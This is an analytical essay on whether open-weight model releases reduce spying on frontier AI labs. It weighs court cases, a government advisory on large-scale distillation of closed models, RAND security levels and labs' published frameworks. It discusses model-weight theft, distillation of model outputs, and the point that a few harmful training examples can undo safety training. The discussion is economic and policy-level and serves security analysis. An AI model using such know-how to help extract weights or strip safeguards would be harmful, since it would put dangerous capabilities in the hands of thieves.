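A company that wants another lab's knowledge can also recruit the people who have it. This is lawful if the recruits bring their skill and experience but not their old employer's secrets, and it avoids the prosecutions that have followed the theft of files. Nobel and colleagues list people as one of the seven components of an AI system, and an open release can't include them. However, a technical report can help recruiters by listing its authors, as DeepSeek's does.

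Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who knew all of an American lab's secrets. He saw this as a failure of security, and a recruit who disclosed trade secrets would be breaking the law. But high pay for expertise that people can lawfully share also reduces the incentive to steal. Suppose a lab's methods are worth $200 million to a rival company, and an attempt to steal them would cost $60 million, including expected punishment, and have a 30% chance of success. The theft would break even, since 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million. If a recruit could lawfully provide the same benefit for $100 million, the company would gain $100 million. Hiring would be more profitable than theft if the recruit provided more than half of the benefit.

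Recruits can also be more useful than stolen documents. One reader of the forum post on working inside an AI company points out that someone who can only read all of a lab's internal information learns less than someone who can run their own experiments there. An engineer with years of that experience can adapt a method to a new employer's chips and data and notice when something goes wrong, while a thief with only a document may not know which details matter.

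No single employee knows everything, however. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a breakthrough. The lab can pay those people well to stay. It also notices when an employee leaves for a competitor and can change its plans, but it may never notice a spy. And a recruit's knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave the lab, while a spy who stays can report each new result.

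Hiring is also a weaker alternative to spying for states than for companies. Many engineers would refuse to work for a foreign government's secret programme or move to a rival country at any salary, and an open offer would reveal what the government was trying to learn. Open release doesn't remove these obstacles, so a government may still spy on a lab whose people it can't hire.

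## Has spying on frontier labs fallen as open models improved?

Free models improved greatly between 2023 and the end of 2026. If they weaken the incentive to steal from labs, there should by now be some sign of it in how often people spy on labs or what they try to take. But the public record is limited mainly to two court cases and a government advisory, and most of it comes from American prosecutors and intelligence agencies.

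### What each claim predicts

If free models make stolen ones less valuable, attempts to steal the weights of released models should become rarer as free models catch up, and criminals and companies should give up before states do. This reasoning gives no definite prediction about spying on chip designs, training methods or business plans, because a free model doesn't replace any of them. Some critics expect spies to shift from the weights of released models to unreleased models and methods. If openness eases the competition over secrets, spying of every kind should fall. If secrecy is futile, leading states should keep getting whatever they want.

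| Claim | Theft of released weights | Spying on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluation | Falls, with weaker thieves giving up first | No definite prediction |
| Displacement | Falls | Rises |
| Calming | Falls | Falls |
| Futility | Leading states keep succeeding | Leading states keep succeeding |

A low number of weight thefts therefore doesn't show which of the first three claims is right. Cases involving methods and plans are more informative.

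These years are also a poor test of the devaluation claim. A thief's gain depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of the free one. Free models became far better between 2024 and 2026, but closed models did too, so the gap changed much less. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier in 2026 by about as much as Meta's Llama 3.1 had in 2024. The devaluation claim could therefore be correct even if a perfect count of thefts showed no decline.

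### No confirmed theft of weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2026, American courts dealt with two prominent cases of suspected spying on AI companies, one at Google and one at OpenAI. Prosecutors did not charge anyone with taking weights in either case.

There was also no confirmed theft in 2023, when the best free models were clearly worse than GPT-4 and a thief would have gained much more by stealing it. The nearest thing to an exception is the one or two leaks that RAND counted, at Meta and Mistral. Because the number of confirmed thefts was already about zero, the lack of them is not evidence that free models reduced spying.

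There could also have been quite a few thefts even though none are publicly known. If *N* thefts happened and each had an independent chance *p* of becoming public, the chance that none did is (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Thefts that took place (*N*) | Chance that none is public if *p* = 5% | If *p* = 20% | If *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
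| 20 | 36% | 1% | About 0% |

If outsiders learn of only one in twenty thefts by skilled state spies, ten thefts would more likely than not leave no public trace. The lack of publicly known thefts is better evidence about other thieves. A criminal group that sells copies, or an activist who publishes them, will usually attract attention, so *p* is high for both. Such people have probably rarely, if ever, stolen a frontier model. But we can't tell from this whether they lacked the motive or the ability, and free models could affect only the motive.

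### The engineer who copied Google's infrastructure

The best-documented theft of AI secrets began before open models were much of a substitute for the best closed ones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. During that period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

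An open-weight release would not have contained any of this, and weights don't help someone build the machines that train them. The dates also make it far-fetched to argue that free models had pushed him away from stealing weights. Anyone who attributes the targeting of methods and hardware in 2026 to displacement has to explain why a thief was already targeting them in 2022.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but let the trade-secret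 convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The judge later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

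The case is therefore much weaker evidence of state espionage than it seemed in January. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and offered to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. This suggests that he hoped for official support, but it doesn't show that he was spying on instructions. The case is still good evidence that an insider can expect a market for this kind of knowledge. In October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on a start-up programme that had given it seed money in exchange for a stake, and on three entities linked to that programme.

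The twelve-month sentence is also a modest deterrent for an insider who stands to get rich from theft, though losing a career at Google is a punishment too. Each trade-secret count carries a maximum of ten years, so seven counts could in theory have meant 70 years.

The public record is also limited because thefts can take a long time to become public. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, 22 months later. If that delay were typical, a theft that began after February 2025 would not be public by December 2026. The public might therefore know almost nothing about thefts that occurred while Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 were available.

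### The recorder in the conference room

The OpenAI case surfaced much faster. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that somebody had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. The recorder's contents were encrypted. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025.

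Prosecutors say cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI put a camera in the room after finding the device and, according to the FBI, filmed him checking behind the television. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial will begin on 20 January 2027 and that prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

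US officials nevertheless presented the arrest as a matter of national security. Prosecutors then alleged in court that Alfozan had frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also alleged that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The defence replied that the official was related to Alfozan's wife by marriage and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on *The Wall Street Journal*'s coverage.

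None of this has yet amounted to an espionage case. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Tse had earlier found it "problematic" that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the entire bond, whatever the amount. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports the defence as saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors answered that it was wrong to presume their investigation was complete.

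A conviction would establish that Alfozan recorded, or tried to record, conversations, but not for whom, since the complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with them. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

If the recorder belonged to a spy, its location fits the displacement claim fairly well. According to the complaint, people in that room often discussed proprietary research, product plans and technical progress that OpenAI had not made public. A free model contains none of this. But a spy would have wanted to overhear such meetings in 2022 too, and a small microphone is cheap enough that recording can be worthwhile even if most conversations are dull. The case would be evidence for displacement only if this kind of spying had become more common, and one alleged recorder can't establish that.

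### What Chinese developers wanted from closed models

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 is more useful as evidence of demand. It describes what the agencies call industrial-scale distillation of American models by six Chinese companies, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Whether distillation is theft is disputed, but the companies put a lot of effort into getting something out of closed models.

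| Company | Period, according to the agencies | Some of the closed models they name |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
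| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 |

At least four of the six, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, publish open weights themselves and could use their own and one another's models for free. They sought closed models too, which suggests that a free near-frontier model isn't enough for everybody. Of the 18 American models that the agencies list for Moonshot, only OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b has open weights. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 came out only weeks after Fable 5, so Moonshot must have started using Fable 5 almost immediately.

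This is strong evidence that a small lead can be valuable to a developer, but weaker evidence about other thieves. A developer that wants to reach the frontier has to learn from models better than its own, so it cares about the part of a closed model's ability that free models lack. A fraudster or a police force that only wants to use a model may be happy with an older one. The advisory therefore undermines the devaluation claim most for rival labs and for states that want to build the best models.

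The advisory also warrants some caution. The agencies give few details that an outsider could check, and at least one of their lists has a problem with dates. They say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 with the help of models including GPT-5, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5. They may have meant later versions of V3. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

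China's commerce ministry denied a related accusation in October, as an accused government would whether or not the accusation was true. The ministry was responding to the sanctions in the Google case, not to the advisory, but its denial covered China's AI progress in general. It attributed this progress to basic research, investment, independent innovation and open cooperation, and said that this progress had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to ABC News.

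### A cheaper way to get much of the same thing

Distillation makes the absence of weight thefts harder to interpret. A company that can learn most of what it wants by paying for a model's answers has less reason to break into a lab, even if no free model exists. If answers cost $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000, a fiftieth of the $10 million that RAND gives as the top of the range for a standard state operation. The buyer doesn't get an exact copy of the model and has to pay for training, but runs much less risk of prosecution or sanctions. So if Chinese developers haven't stolen weights, the reason may be that they could buy outputs, and open release may have had little effect.

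The two explanations are hard to separate because distilled models are often released as open models, so closed labs have unwillingly helped make the models that reduce the value of stealing from them. If the agencies are right, the quality of Kimi K3 depended partly on access to Claude Fable 5, and anyone could then download Kimi K3.

This could change if labs follow the agencies' advice to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If open developers lose access to closed models and fall five months behind instead of two, the spy agency that breaks even at a four-month lead would go from an expected loss of $30 million to an expected gain of 0.3 × $50 million × 5 − $60 million = $15 million. A company that had relied on distillation would also have a new reason to steal. Labs should therefore expect some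 of this demand to shift to theft, but that isn't a good reason to tolerate distillation, since a lab may lose more from it than from a somewhat higher risk of theft.

### Why a longer list of cases would not settle it

Even if dozens of thefts had come to light by the end of 2026, free models could easily still be discouraging spies, though critics of open release would probably treat the thefts as proof that they weren't.

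The number of known cases depends on how hard people look for them. The FBI's director said after the arrest at OpenAI that protecting American AI was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and the company used its own models to work out where the recorder had come from. If investigators discover one of ten thefts in one year and three of six in a later year, known cases triple even though thefts fall by 40%.

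Labs also have more worth stealing than they did in 2023. *AI Security Priorities* describes a model's weights as the end product of a developer's entire investment, and that investment has grown very quickly. Suppose the value of having the better model rises from $5 million to $50 million a month, while its lead over free models shrinks from 12 months to three. The value of stealing the better model instead of using a free one then rises from $60 million to $150 million. If the lead had stayed at 12 months, it would have risen to $600 million. In this example, open release removes three quarters of the incentive to steal, but the incentive is still two and a half times as large as before.

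Nobody can observe how much spying there would be if the added value were $600 million. A free model becomes available to every spy on the same day and competes with every closed lab at once, so there is no unaffected group of labs to use for comparison.

A researcher with access to labs' incident logs could still estimate the effect of an open release by comparing attempts to steal model weights with attempts to steal chip designs. Free models are a substitute for closed weights but not for chip designs, so attempts on chip designs might indicate how much spying would have grown without the release. Suppose companies record 20 attempts on each in the year before a strong open release, then 25 on weights and 40 on chip designs in the year after. If attempts on weights had also doubled, there would have been 40, so by this estimate the release prevented 15.

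Displacement makes this calculation unreliable, however. If ten of the 40 attempts on chip designs came from spies who would otherwise have gone after weights, attempts on chips would have risen only to 30 without the release, and attempts on weights would have reached 35. The total would be 65 with or without the release, so the apparent success would consist entirely of spies changing targets. To detect this, the researcher would need to know who made each attempt, and a spy's identity is usually the hardest thing to find out.

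### The precedent of the atomic bomb

Governments have published part of a valuable secret before. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States released the Smyth Report, which described the physics and organisation behind the atomic bomb but left out the details needed to build one. Soviet spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had already passed on some of those details, and Fuchs kept giving the Soviet Union nuclear secrets after the report came out.

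The Smyth Report example fits the critics' argument, since publishing the outline didn't satisfy a state that wanted the rest. As with an open-weight release, the most useful know-how stayed secret. But the report only described the bomb, while someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets a working model that can do much of what a closed one can. Kimi K3 should therefore reduce the demand for stolen copies of closed models far more than the Smyth Report reduced the demand for bomb designs. The comparison is closer for training methods. Much like a physicist who had read the Smyth Report, a rival lab that reads a technical report without the data recipes has a better idea of which secrets to ask a spy for.

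## Do labs that publish their models guard unreleased ones less well?

A lab that publishes its models still has unreleased ones to protect. Critics of open release suspect that such labs guard them badly, for two reasons. First, a lab loses little if someone steals a model it plans to release soon, so it has less reason to pay for protection. Second, people who are used to sharing their work may be careless with what they are supposed to keep secret. If either reason holds, open release could make theft easier while making the stolen models less valuable.

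### The incentive to spend less

If someone steals an unreleased model, the lab loses exclusive use of it only until the date it planned to publish the model. Let *T* now be the number of months until that date, and *m* the value to the lab of a month of exclusivity. A security measure that reduces the chance of theft by *r* is then worth *r* × *m* × *T*.

Suppose *m* is $20 million and a $15 million measure reduces the chance of theft from 0.3 to 0.1, so *r* is 0.2.

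| Months until publication (*T*) | Value of the measure to the lab | Gain after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 × $20m × 12 = $48m | +$33m |
| 2 | 0.2 × $20m × 2 = $8m | −$7m |

The lab buys the measure only in the first case. The measure breaks even when the lab waits just under four months to publish, so a lab that publishes sooner leaves its model less well protected, even if everyone there is careful.

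The example probably understates the value of security to a lab that publishes its models. The lab may release several models a year, and one measure can protect them all. If it publishes four a year and keeps each secret for two months, it has eight months of exclusivity to protect, and the measure is worth $32 million a year. The lab also keeps many of its training methods secret after publication. If those are worth $200 million and the same measure reduces the chance of losing them by 0.1, it is worth another $20 million. A measure that protects only the model files would not provide this additional benefit.

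A month may also be worth much more than $20 million. If *T* is two months, the lab should buy the measure when a month is worth more than $37.5 million. Zuckerberg thinks even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, so by his reasoning Meta should pay to protect a model it will publish in two months.

A poorly guarded model that a lab will soon publish is not a very attractive target, because the thief's lead, like the lab's, ends when the model is released. Weak security is much worse if the lab guards a model lightly because it expects to publish it, and then keeps it private.

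### Harm that the lab does not pay for

The lab's calculation leaves out harm to other people. A thief may take a model before anyone has tested how dangerous it is and the people who maintain important software have had time to prepare. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai gave more people access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Anyone who had stolen the weights at the start would have had the model without going through any of these steps.

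If an early theft would do $100 million of harm to others, the measure in the example is worth 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million to them and $8 million to the lab. The total of $28 million exceeds the measure's $15 million cost, but the lab still won't buy it because only $8 million of that benefit goes to the lab. Closed labs don't pay for harm to others either, but a closed lab with a twelve-month secret buys the measure to protect itself, and this also protects everyone else.

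For a model that does come out two months later, $100 million may be too high, because the theft gives criminals the weights only two months early. The released model's safety training may not stop them from misusing it, since Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo such training.

The critics' argument is more persuasive for models that the lab decides not to publish. Under the framework, developers should suspend a release if a model crosses certain red lines, such as those for cyberattacks and biological threats. A lab that had planned to keep the model secret for two months then has to keep it secret indefinitely, and improving security at that point is too late if the model has already been stolen. If one model in twenty turns out this way, and its theft would do $2 billion of harm, the measure prevents 0.2 × 0.05 × $2 billion = $20 million of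 expected harm per model. For society, the measure would therefore be worth the money even if all the other models were harmless.

A cautious open-weight lab may face this problem more often than a closed one. Tse and colleagues argue that a capability can be acceptable in a model the developer hosts but too dangerous in one anyone can download. A lab that follows this reasoning will sometimes hold back the weights of a model that a closed lab would sell access to without much worry.

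Testing also creates dangerous models that the lab never means to publish. Tse and colleagues think a lab needs to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes before releasing it openly, to see how capable it becomes. OpenAI did this before it published its GPT-oss models in August 2025, training versions to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. A thief who stole such a version would avoid the work of making one, but the advantage would be temporary, because anyone with enough skill and computing power could make their own from the published weights.

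The framework covers misuse after release at length but barely mentions keeping the weights secret before then. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the framework supplements a more general one for frontier models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to protecting their riskiest models from theft throughout development, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A signatory that plans to publish a model therefore has the same duty before release as one that doesn't. The code is voluntary, though. Mistral committed to it, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), but Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

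The code also includes a version of the devaluation claim, because it exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. This makes sense for old models, but a regulator should apply the exemption cautiously, because a model can be worse overall than the best open one and still be better at something dangerous.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's five security levels provide a common scale for comparing how well labs guard their weights.

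| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker working alone | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. RAND's security levels describe what a lab's defences can withstand, so announcing level 4 is not enough to reach it.

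### What the labs have promised

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. In these documents, companies explain how they will handle the risks of more capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, names twelve companies with such policies and lists the security of model weights as a shared element. METR's twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Mistral.

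The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) describes the commitments in more detail. Google's are the easiest to place on RAND's scale. Google recommends at least level 2 for models that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. A model that automates AI research might well attract a leading state's top-priority operation, which even level 4 isn't designed to stop. Google adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the specific measures RAND attached to each level.

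Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it already uses for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI requires security controls for models that reach a "High" level of capability. It also requires safeguards during the development of any model it expects to reach the next level, "Critical", even if it never releases that model. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers.

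Meta's position is less clear. The Institute's summary of the safeguards in Meta's April 2026 framework lists refusals, misuse classifiers and identity checks, but no protections against theft. The summary may be incomplete, and METR counted an earlier version of the framework among those that cover weight security.

At the time of the Index, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had no frameworks of their own, but all three had signed general pledges. Mistral's, from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, refers to "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". The Chinese pledge that DeepSeek and Alibaba signed covers encryption and access controls for data, and protection of the software and hardware that run AI systems, but a lab could do all of that and still guard its weights poorly.

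| Lab | Published commitment on security | Overall score in the Index | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Maintain or improve its existing protections | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | Controls that depend on capability, some during development | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on capability | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | A framework, with unclear commitments on theft | 1.32 | C− |
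| Alibaba | A pledge on data and infrastructure | 0.87 | D− |
| DeepSeek | The same pledge as Alibaba | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | A pledge that mentions unreleased weights | 0.33 | F |
| Moonshot | Not among METR's twelve | Not graded | Not graded |

The closed labs clearly promise more, but their promises are not very demanding either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks and found that a company that adopted the best practices of all the others would score only 54%, three times the current median.

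Open releases may also weaken closed labs' promises about safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other developers' models already create. If it does, it must say so publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI may therefore have grounds to relax its safeguards if someone publishes a dangerous model without much protection. That would be reasonable for a model no better than the published one, but it would make a better model easier to steal.

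### What the grades measure

The scores in the Index are very weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a model, even though they seem to support the critics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all score above 2, and every lab known for open weights scores below 1.4. To produce the scores, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including military use, whistleblowing policies and watermarks. The Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it.

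The only grades that address the question directly are older and show a much smaller difference. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had a category for preparing for extreme security. In July 2025, the closed labs Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 5%, 3% and 0%. Meta and DeepSeek, which publish their models, also scored 0%. If those scores were fair, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were only slightly better prepared than the labs that publish their models, and OpenAI was no better prepared.

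The gap in the Index could also have several explanations other than open release. One is how much each company disclosed, since the experts relied mostly on public documents and a survey. The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the survey. They may have had little to report, but not answering would have lowered their scores even if their security was excellent.

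Chinese developers publish little about safety in general. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, although the companies may have run other tests privately. Companies that don't publish their safety tests are unlikely to describe their defences against spies. Withholding those details can even be good security, because they would help an attacker.

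Differences between open and closed labs could also come from differences in national regulations and customs. Every lab in the Index from outside the United States publishes weights, and nearly all the American ones keep their best models closed. The comparison within the United States is inconclusive, since Meta scores below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but twice as high as xAI, whose leading models are closed.

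Company size also matters, because good security has large fixed costs. Google can afford a $15 million measure much more easily than Mistral can. But size doesn't explain the low scores of Meta and Alibaba, which are both rich and have long experience of protecting customers' data. Alibaba also has a company-wide security team that works alongside the one for its Qwen models. That should help protect weights, but an index of AI safety may give little credit for it.

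There have been too few actual thefts to show whether labs that publish their models guard unreleased ones less well. RAND counted one or two leaks, at Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, while the two court cases of 2026 involve Google and OpenAI.

A better test would be to hire the same team of hackers to try to reach the unreleased weights at both kinds of lab, comparing labs of similar size in the same country. Until someone does this, the published record supports the claim that most open-weight labs promise less security, but not that their unreleased models are easier to steal.

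### Secrecy at labs that publish

The argument from habit is weaker than the argument from incentive, because labs that publish weights can be very secretive about other things. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports. These restrictions suggest that the company cares about keeping secrets.

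Travel restrictions mainly protect what employees know, which is much of what stays secret after DeepSeek publishes a model. The restrictions could also reflect what the Chinese government wants. They are therefore good evidence that a lab can publish models and still guard its methods closely, but they reveal little about how well DeepSeek protects the weights of its next model.

OpenAI publishes its GPT-oss models and Google its Gemma models, while both keep their best models closed. There is no public sign that publishing some weights has made either company less careful with the rest. In the formula, *T* is long or unlimited for OpenAI's best models, so protecting them is worthwhile even though GPT-oss is public. The underinvestment argument applies to labs that publish their best models soon after training them, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and much less to labs that publish only weaker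 ones.

Staged releases also require open-weight labs to keep their weights secret for longer, as Z.ai had to while its partners tested GLM-5.3. The delay makes security more valuable to the lab, but it also gives thieves more time to steal the weights. If the partners have their own copies, thieves also have more places to steal them from. Giving partners access through Z.ai's servers instead would avoid that problem.

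### Meta's changes of policy

Meta's repeated changes to its release policy allow something close to a before-and-after comparison within one company. It published its best Llama models in 2024, but by 2026 its newest models were closed, including Muse Spark 1.1, which *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists among July's major releases. In August Meta partly reversed course with Muse Glimmer, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that Meta promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks.

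If the incentive argument is right, Meta should have improved its security when it stopped publishing its best models. Its record does look better over that period. Özcan and colleagues complained in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. In April 2026, when its newest models were closed, Meta published a more detailed framework. It also rose from sixth to fourth place in the Index between winter 2025 and summer 2026.

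But this evidence is only suggestive. The Index doesn't measure how well labs protect their weights, and Meta had other reasons to improve its framework. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the Future of Life Institute notes that other companies also expanded theirs as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

Meta's reversals suggest a reason for open-weight labs to invest more in security than the simple formula implies. A lab has to build its defences before it knows whether it will publish the model. If the lab in the example has a 25% chance of changing its mind and keeping the model secret for 12 months instead of two, the expected wait is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5 months. The measure is then worth 0.2 × $20 million × 4.5 = $18 million, which is more than it costs, so the lab would buy it.

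Meta is also making such a change more likely. In his August essay, published by Meta, Zuckerberg says the company's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. If they take this seriously, they will sometimes delay or stop a release, and Meta will have to guard a model it had expected to publish.

### Giving the government a copy

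Zuckerberg has proposed that labs share training checkpoints with the US government and contribute technical staff, which could also affect how secure unreleased models are. The risk of theft depends heavily on whether the government would receive the weights or use the checkpoints on the lab's own servers, and he doesn't specify which.

If the government receives the weights, an unreleased model exists in more places, and a thief needs to break into only one. Suppose three agencies each hold a copy, and each has an independent 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year. If the lab's own chance is *p*, the chance that a thief gets the model that year is 1 − (1 − *p*) × 0.95³.

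| Chance of theft at the lab (*p*) | Chance of theft anywhere with three more copies |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 40% |

The extra copies matter most for a well-guarded lab, whose risk rises eightfold in this example. They could also make a security measure at the lab less effective. Cutting the lab's own risk from 30% to 10% reduces the total risk by 17 percentage points instead of 20, because a thief can still steal a copy from an agency. A lab that was already unsure whether security was worth the money would have slightly less reason to buy it.

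Government copies could be much safer than this. An agency that keeps the model on an isolated classified network might have a 1% chance of losing it, and a single copy there would raise a well-guarded lab's risk only from 2% to 3%. An early training checkpoint is also less useful to a thief than the finished model, but Zuckerberg wants officials to have early access to the most powerful models, so they would have to receive the later, more valuable checkpoints too. A spy who saw several checkpoints in a row could also tell how fast the lab was improving.

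The proposal's benefit may outweigh the added risk. If officials use a checkpoint to repair a power grid's software before the model is finished, a thief who later steals the model can do less damage with it. Officials could get most of this benefit by using the checkpoint on the lab's servers, alongside the lab's engineers. That would follow RAND's advice to keep copies on as few systems as possible, although each official with access would be another person spies could recruit.

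## Would open release calm a race between states?

Jordan's forum post on theft suggests that better security at AI labs could make states race harder, because the winner would keep its lead for longer.

Suppose a state gains $10 billion a month from being the only one with a very powerful AI, and loses $10 billion a month when its rival is the only one. Until the loser steals the model, winning the race is worth $20 billion a month more than losing it. If the theft takes two months, the total difference is $40 billion. If better security stretches this to 12 months, the difference is $240 billion, and both states have reason to spend far more on the race.

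Jordan also notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build powerful AI, even though states can probably break into such labs. If theft really removed the reward for building it, nobody would pay that much. Investors probably don't need a permanent lead. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that copying an idea takes time, so its originator can profit from a short monopoly even if the idea is free to all. A foreign spy agency is also unlikely to take a lab's customers. Weak security therefore probably does little to slow companies down. The argument that theft discourages racing applies better to governments, which care about their lead over each other. Jordan adds that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

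*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) turns the argument into a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. If adversaries can spy on the project, they may keep pace with it, but if they can't, they may attack it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risk of losing a lead to theft or cyberattack should modestly lower what a state expects to gain from racing. It doesn't treat this as conclusive, since AI may help labs secure themselves.

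### Does publication work like a leak?

Open release has the same effect as a leak only if the winner releases the winning model. If someone else releases a slightly weaker one, the winner still has a lead.

The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* considers a company whose revenue depends on how much better its model is than the best free one, and concludes that better open models reduce the incentive to race. This conclusion depends on an important condition. Suppose the company sells a model of quality 60 and could train one of quality 100.

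| Quality of the best free model | Revenue without the new model | Revenue with it | Gain from training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 58 | 2 | 42 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A free near-frontier model reduces a company's revenue, but doesn't reduce what the company gains by training its next model. That gain falls only once the free model is better than the one the company already sells.

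Governments may respond differently. One reply to the post suggests that open models could reduce the profit incentive to race while increasing the strategic one. A government that had given up on catching up might rejoin the race if a free model brought its own researchers close to the frontier.

### A lead as time for safety

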